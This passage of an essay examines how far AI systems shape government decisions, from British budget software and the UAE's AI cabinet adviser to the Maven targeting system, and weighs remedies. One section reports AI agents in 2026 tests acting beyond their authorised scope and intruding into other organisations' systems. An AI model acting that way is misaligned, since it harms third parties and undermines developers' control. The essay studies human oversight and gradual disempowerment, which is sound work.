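A chancellor from another party would almost certainly have produced a different review, so the software did not decide the main priorities. It could still have affected the result at the margins. Suppose it gave higher marks to bids with plenty of evidence. A department that built roads could count journeys and minutes saved, but one that ran youth clubs might have little to count, so its bids would look weaker even if the clubs did more good. Over time, departments would learn to write bids that the software rated highly. Officials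 would then be trying to persuade the software, which is one of the signs of real authority that Aghion and Tirole suggest looking for.

Ministers chose this course. At a cabinet meeting in November 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described how AI could transform the state. Simon Case, then the most senior civil servant, told Dunn that ministers who had found governing difficult reacted with "real enthusiasm" because AI seemed to offer a way out. In the later Spending Review, the government gave £2 billion to AI and told departments to make large savings. Other politicians could have decided differently, but a department that cuts staff because it expects AI to do their work may find it hard to go back.

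Dunn worries more about who makes the software. The products the British government uses run on models from the United States and China, so ministers can cancel a contract but cannot change how the underlying model was trained. Someone who had been closely involved in the government's use of AI told him of a struggle between the engineers who build the models, the plutocrats who own them and the politicians who want to control them.

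### An adviser in the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has publicly gone further than Britain. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would track the effects of laws daily and suggest amendments. The government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

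In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. He said it would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice.

An advisory member cannot make law, and the country's rulers still approve and issue every federal law. The plan does, however, give AI a part in setting the agenda, a role Rama never promised for Diella. If the system found that tenants won four out of five disputes with landlords, it might recommend changing the law. But the figure could mean either that the law favours tenants too much or that many landlords break it. Someone has to decide which explanation is right before an amendment makes sense,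 and ministers might not notice that the system's recommendation already assumes one of them.

Greater speed could make this harder to notice. If AI shortens the drafting of a law from ten weeks to three, ministers lose nothing if they still spend the same amount of time discussing it. But if the government saves time by discussing laws less, the system's first draft will matter more.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out how often the cabinet follows the system's advice, because the cabinet does not publish its deliberations. The country also has no opposition party that could take the question to court, as Albania's did, and no change of government that would show whether new leaders got different advice.

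### The cases against the five tests

The table sets out who held each kind of power on the public evidence.

| Case | Agenda | Information | Override | Carrying out | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Prime minister and state bodies | Officials, with AI files and risk analysis planned | Officials | Officials | Prime minister |
| Path to Rebirth's AI | Party members | Unknown | Party members, as far as is known | Party members | Party members |
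| Kristersson and Lee | The leader | Officials and chatbots | The leader | Officials | The leader can stop asking |
| Trump and Grok | Trump, though what Grok proposed is unknown | Advisers, agencies and Grok | Trump | Armed forces | Trump can stop asking |
| Westminster | Ministers and officials, partly through AI analysis | Officials and AI summaries | Ministers and Parliament, if they know where to look | Officials | Ministers can cancel contracts |
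| United Arab Emirates | Cabinet, with amendments suggested by AI | Officials and AI, under the announced plans | Cabinet and rulers | Officials | Cabinet |

In every row of the table, people can override the AI and carry out the decision themselves. None of these governments has reached the point where payments stop if the finance minister cancels her system. AI has advanced furthest in supplying information, and in Britain and the Emirates it also helps set the agenda. Losses of control over information and agendas are hard to notice, so the table cannot show whether any of these leaders has lost effective authority.

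An AI system's title is a poor guide to its influence. Diella holds the highest office of any of these systems, but nobody has shown that it has changed who won a contract. The model that wrote part of a British act has no office, yet the text it wrote is now law. The chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship had no official role either, but according to the published account, it risked causing a military confrontation.

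Giving an AI system a title can even make it easier to control, because people watch it more closely. Diella's appointment led to a court challenge, questions in parliament and an investigation by reporters within a year. TRT World argues that the Albanian and Japanese appointments made visible a kind of government that had long operated quietly as "decision support". But the publicity could also serve as one of Bagehot's disguises, because an opposition busy arguing about an avatar in national dress may pay less attention to the software that flags companies as risky.

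### What records would show

None of these governments is known to publish records good enough to show how much influence these systems have. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The records contain his questions and ChatGPT's answers, but they cannot show what he would have thought without those answers.

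A useful record would therefore include an official's provisional decision before she saw the advice, her question, the documents the system could read, its answer and her final decision. She would also need to record the exact version of the model and any standing instructions its supplier had given it, because companies often change both. If the answer was a summary, the government would also have to keep the original papers so that someone could check what the summary had left out.

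With such records, a government could later put the same questions to a different model. Suppose officials in a spending review changed their minds on 30 of 200 bids after reading an AI analysis. If a second model gave the same advice on 24 of those 30, the choice of supplier could have affected at most six of the changes. Investigators could do the same with the Venezuelan conversation if somebody kept it. If several chatbots gave the same answer about Maduro, it would be hard to argue that Musk's company had steered the president, though the answer might still have encouraged him.

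The comparison would miss errors that all the models share and options that none of them proposed. To find those options, investigators would need to talk to people who knew the subject and had not used AI. They also could not tell from the logs what a president was thinking, since he might have decided before he typed anything.

Leaders can reasonably object that a prime minister who expects to read her questions to an AI in a newspaper may stop asking the foolish ones, which are often the most useful. The usual answer is to keep the records now and release them later, as the US Presidential Records Act does with a president's papers after he leaves office. Independent auditors could examine secret records sooner.

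According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the National Archives has advised American agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on it to make decisions. If the Justice Department is right about the Presidential Records Act, a president would not have to keep such records, even after consulting a chatbot about an invasion.

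## Whether leaders could refuse or reverse the handover

People can still override every AI system in these cases, so leaders can still choose how much to hand over. But a leader might feel unable to refuse because refusing would give a rival state an advantage over hers. If she or her successor later regretted the decision, reversing it might require greater sacrifices than either was willing to make.

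### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to keep human review of military decisions or delegate those decisions to AI, which acts faster. The table gives the payoffs, with State A's first.

| | B keeps human review | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates to AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that delegates alone gets 4 because it can act before its rival, which gets 1. If both delegate, neither has an advantage and a crisis could escalate before anyone stopped it, so each gets 2.

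State A does better by delegating, whatever State B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps human review, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept human review. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The American general Chris Donahue, whose troops used AI to find targets for Ukraine, expressed the same idea to the journalist Katrina Manson: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." Kraus (2026) quotes the remark in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

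These payoffs leave out what a leader loses by giving up control of her own forces. If only a state that delegates bears this loss, *c*, then delegating brings 4 − *c* against a rival that keeps review and 2 − *c* against one that delegates. Keeping review still brings 3 and 1, respectively. If *c* is greater than 1, keeping review is better in both cases, so both states keep it and get 3 each without a treaty.

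A smaller loss harms both states without deterring them from delegating. If *c* is 0.8, both delegate and get 1.2 each. If *c* is 1.2, both keep review and get 3 each. Leaders therefore do worst when losing control is almost serious enough to deter them.

Only losses that the leader foresees and cares about will affect her choice. Suppose the full loss is 2, but she gives it only 40 per cent of its weight because most of it will come after she leaves office. It then counts as 0.8, and she delegates. She might do the same if the loss fell mainly on her soldiers or on another country. A small, early failure in her own army could therefore do more to preserve human review than a disaster ten years later. This also makes gradual disempowerment particularly hard to deter, since no single step seems to do much harm.

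If *c* is too small to deter them, the two states could still promise each other to keep review. Leaving *c* aside, a state that secretly broke the promise would gain 1 a year until its rival found out and delegated too. After that, it would get 1 a year less than if both had kept it. A president who cared only about her four-year term would gain overall if she could hide the cheating for more than two years. She probably could, because a rival can count missile silos by satellite but cannot see whether an officer thought about a recommendation before approving it.

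Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, argues that a treaty limiting AI weapons would benefit both China and the United States but is unlikely. Drawing on Manson's book, it says earlier talks at the United Nations failed partly because America mostly wanted to keep its technological lead and China mostly wanted to slow America down.

But the advantage of delegating alone may be smaller than leaders think. If AI made mistakes that human reviewers would have caught, a state that delegated alone might get a payoff of only 2.5 instead of 4. Neither state would then want to delegate as long as it expected the other to keep human review, so they would need reassurance about each other more than penalties.

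In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss reasons to doubt that faster targeting wins wars. Manson mentions Russia's failure to assess Ukraine's will to fight, which no number of targets would have corrected. She also suspects that American officials played up the threat of Chinese AI a little to justify their own programme. Her reason is that American military documents discussed the idea before Chinese ones did. If she is right, the United States helped create the race it cites as its reason for delegating to AI.

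Adopting AI targeting also takes time. In *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming—But Not as Fast as You Think* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Feldstein argues that a military cannot simply download such a system, because it also needs surveillance, data pipelines and battle management software. This delay gives a cautious state more time before its rivals pull ahead. But a state that waited too long could not catch up quickly, so a nervous leader might see the delay as a reason to start now.

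### Human approval in the Iran war

The American military's Maven Smart System shows how quickly AI can change the work of human reviewers. It grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and the data company Palantir now builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, explains how an officer uses it:

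1. AI models search video, satellite images and other data, and mark a possible target with a yellow box.
2. The officer selects the target, and the system ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
3. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

The United States used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards.

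The rise from about 100 to 5,000 targets a day is therefore a rise in capacity, and American forces did not strike that many. The claim that language models brought a fivefold gain comes from an anonymous official in Manson's book. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports a statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that the military had used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. This fits a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

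Stanley also said that a human always analyses the situation. The amount of analysis possible depends on the number of people as well as the number of targets. The table shows how much time reviewers would have for each target if they spent twelve hours a day only on reviewing.

| Targets a day | One commander | Team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 340 (average struck) | 2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 (first day) | 43 seconds | 14 minutes |
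| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |

A team of 20 is realistic. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of about that size performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 people had in the Iraq war. At 340 targets a day, such a team could consider each strike carefully, and planners can study fixed targets long before a war. At 5,000 a day, the team might have time to confirm that an image showed a missile launcher, but not to find out who lived nearby.

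People may also take less time to decide than they have. One officer told Manson he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that automation bias could turn approval into a "mere formality". American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which Manson considers vague enough to let people supervise decisions instead of making them. She argues that promising that a human will always decide isn't enough. The public also needs to know how long that person had to decide and whether he was more inclined to doubt the machine or himself.

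More time would not have prevented every error. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show its conversion into a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Even with an hour to review the strike, someone who checked it only against the same maps would still have approved it.

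Lyndon Johnson went through lists of bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch with his advisers, but nobody could do that in a campaign with 340 targets a day. A president can still decide what kinds of target to attack and how much danger to civilians to accept. The White House counted 1,450 sites in Iran's industrial base among those struck. Had Trump ruled out industrial sites, his forces would presumably have left them alone, so he could have effective authority over that question without reviewing individual targets. But he would depend on others to notice that the system had put a school on the list.

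### Taking the work back

In 2017, Project Maven sent algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia, who were among the first to receive its software. The troops found the algorithms useless and disconnected them, which was easy because they still had their old screens and people trained to watch them. Giving up Maven now would be much harder.

A commander who wanted to switch off the AI system would first need people to do its work. If 20 officers now do what once took 2,000, the others have retired or moved to different work. People can relearn a skill if someone still remembers it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary, and began again in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. But it is much easier to bring back a few hours of lessons in an old technique that has good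 textbooks than to rebuild a targeting staff of thousands or a finance ministry's team of forecasters.

The commander would also need the older systems that Maven replaced, which Croxton (2026) numbers at "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. All the combatant commands, the large formations through which the United States fights wars, now use Maven, and CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. AI is also spreading through ordinary office software. People come to regard it as normal there, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI. A minister who wanted to remove AI from her department might not be able to list everywhere it was in use.

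Dependence on a supplier is a separate problem. The Pentagon discovered this when it fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the language model inside Maven. Trump's order to stop using Claude allowed six months for the change, and American forces reportedly kept using it in Iran in the meantime. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified networks takes a lot of work.

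Trump could still drop this supplier. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to provide models for classified networks, and Michael promised never to depend on a single model again. Replacing Palantir would probably take longer, because its platform combines the data and the working methods. Manson and her interviewer, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, discuss whether Palantir has become too central for the Pentagon to hold it to account. The dispute was about which company's AI the military would use, and nobody proposed giving the work back to people.

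Leaders can therefore usually still reverse the handover, but they may not think it worth the cost. Suppose that an AI system's bad decisions cost a country $2 billion a year more than human decisions would, and that replacing the system would cost $10 billion once. Replacing it would save the country $40 billion over twenty years. But a president with a four-year term would see only $8 billion of those savings while in office, so she would leave the system in place, and each of her successors would have the same reason to do so.

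### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope in tests and got into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then paused some of their training or testing, and OpenAI also held back a new model that did not reliably stay within its limits.

The pauses are good evidence that people can still stop advanced AI. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to continue, and no court had ordered them to stop. The game helps explain why they paused. The failures came early, were visible, and damaged the companies responsible, so *c* was large for the people making the decision.

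But they stopped systems that were still in training or testing, on which no army or ministry relied. A government that paused the system running its benefit payments would have to explain to millions of people why their money had not arrived. The pauses were also partial and mostly temporary, and OpenAI had further incidents after its first one. In the most serious case, the organisation under attack reported the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The ability to shut a system down helps little when the people in charge don't yet know that they need to.

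### Laws and watchdogs

Rozenshtein's account of an AI-enabled presidency is largely a warning, but it ends with some possible remedies. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in these remedies, and he raises most of the objections himself.

| Type of remedy | What it would involve | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| New laws | Congress authorises highly capable AI before the executive branch uses it; emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed; a person takes part in critical decisions | The president can veto the law, interpret it narrowly or classify the system; the person may approve everything |
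| Better oversight | An inspector general for AI, with access to secrets; technical experts for Congress and the courts; audits of companies that sell AI to the government | The agencies may win over the inspector; Congress and judges may understand the system and still defer to the president |
| Constitutional interpretation | Courts allow Congress to regulate the executive's AI, and require openness and meaningful human oversight | Most judges don't understand AI well; both parties want presidential power when they hold it |

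Authorisation before use is the most valuable of these for preventing an irreversible handover, because Congress would decide while officials were still doing the work and it was easy to refuse. Expiry dates could also help by shifting the burden from those who want to remove a system to those who want to keep it. But if an agency had dismissed the people who used to do the work, Congress would have to choose between renewing the system and stopping the service. An expiry date would therefore need to come with a rule that the agency keep enough trained staff to manage without the AI.

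The oversight remedies depend on officials whom the president cannot easily dismiss. O'Keefe and colleagues cite recent mass firings of inspectors general as a concern, and the Supreme Court has since strengthened the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. An inspector who worked for Congress would be safer from dismissal, though the president's staff could still refuse to show her a classified system.

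### AI that obeys the law

Rozenshtein also suggests building legal limits into the AI itself, so that it would refuse an unlawful order no matter who gave it. This would restore some of the resistance that presidents face from officials and would lose if software replaced them, and it would work as fast as the software does. However, Rozenshtein cautions that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

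Part of the difficulty is deciding whose interpretation of the law counts. An AI that kept White House records would have to choose between the Presidential Records Act and the Justice Department's opinion that the Act is unconstitutional. If its developers told it to accept the department's opinions, the president's lawyers could change what it treated as lawful. If they told it to reach its own view, the AI would be settling a constitutional dispute.

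O'Keefe and colleagues turn this idea into a research agenda, mostly of open questions. They ask whether government AI could automatically comply with court orders, which would mean that someone outside the executive branch interpreted the law for it. That would work well for a clear order to stop deporting a named person. It would be harder if two courts disagreed, and too late if the system had finished its work before a judge heard the case. They also ask whether military AI should have some legal limits that commanders cannot override, and whether an enemy could exploit those limits. If an army always refused to fire near hospitals, for example, the enemy might place its artillery beside them.

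An AI system might automatically report abuses to Congress, answer its subpoenas or send live updates to a committee. This would replace some of the whistleblowers that a government loses when AI replaces its staff. However, the system would need to distinguish real abuses from lawful secrets, and if it often got this wrong, presidents would have a good argument for turning the reports off. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts and Congress may need better AI of their own to keep up with the executive. That could preserve the balance between the branches while making all three more dependent on AI.

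The agenda's questions about procurement come closest to addressing how leaders could reverse the handover. One is whether Congress should by default have to approve each AI system for each function. Under that rule, a system that Congress approved for summarising asylum files could not start deciding the cases without another vote. Congress would probably struggle to judge hundreds of systems, so it might do better to require approval only for those that spend money, use force or decide people's rights.

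Even an AI that obeys every law could take over a government by making the decisions that the law seldom settles, such as how much to spend on roads or whether to accept a peace offer. Requiring AI to follow the law mainly protects against a leader who wants to misuse the AI, and does much less when a leader has stopped making decisions.

### Decisions kept for people

A government could instead name certain decisions that it will never delegate. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The game suggests why two rivals who agree on so little else about AI could agree on this. Delegating the decision would save only minutes, while the loss from a mistake would be immediate and enormous, so *c* is well above 1 for both countries.

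Fear of a surprise attack can weaken such a rule. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. If an attack killed the country's leaders, the system could pass the power to retaliate to a few officers in a bunker, who would have launched the missiles themselves.

The rule also covers only the final decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. He had grounds for doubt that did not come from the computer. If a president had ten minutes to decide and got all her warnings, intelligence and military options from one AI system, she could follow its advice and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made. Leaders who reserve a decision for themselves therefore also need some source of information about it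 that is independent of the AI.

Deciding what else belongs on the list is hard. Declaring war and suspending an election are obvious candidates, since they are rare and slow enough for people to discuss. But a state may go to war through a series of smaller steps that nobody would think to reserve for people, such as moving ships or answering a cyberattack.

### Competing suppliers and developers' rules

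A government that bought AI from several companies could drop any one of them much more easily. The Pentagon chose this remedy after its dispute with Anthropic, but the systems may all run on a single platform such as Palantir's. Having several suppliers also does not preserve human skills, because a ministry with four AI suppliers needs no more human forecasters than a ministry with one.

Competition also makes a supplier's refusal less of a restraint on a government, which can more easily turn to another company. When Google gave up its work on Maven after protests by its staff, Microsoft and Amazon were willing to continue, and Google's algorithms went on supporting operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. When Anthropic refused to remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Google was among the companies that were more accommodating. Always having another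 supplier protects a president well against blackmail by any one of them, but it also leaves the public less protected against abuses by the president.

The last of these safeguards is developers' own published rules. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes between gradually letting AI do more on its own and giving it high-stakes power that people could not take back. Anthropic urges extreme caution about granting such irrevocable power and wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused.

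These rules address the danger directly, and a company can apply them without waiting for a legislature. But Anthropic can revise its constitution at any time, and the constitution doesn't cover some of its specialised models. Other companies don't have to adopt similar rules, and a government that dislikes Anthropic's rules can buy from a competitor.

The rules also depend on someone recognising a grant of irrevocable power when it happens. The finance ministry in the earlier budget example never made such a grant. It handed AI the drafting, then the forecasts, and later the payments, and at each stage the minister could have truthfully told parliament that she was free to change her mind.
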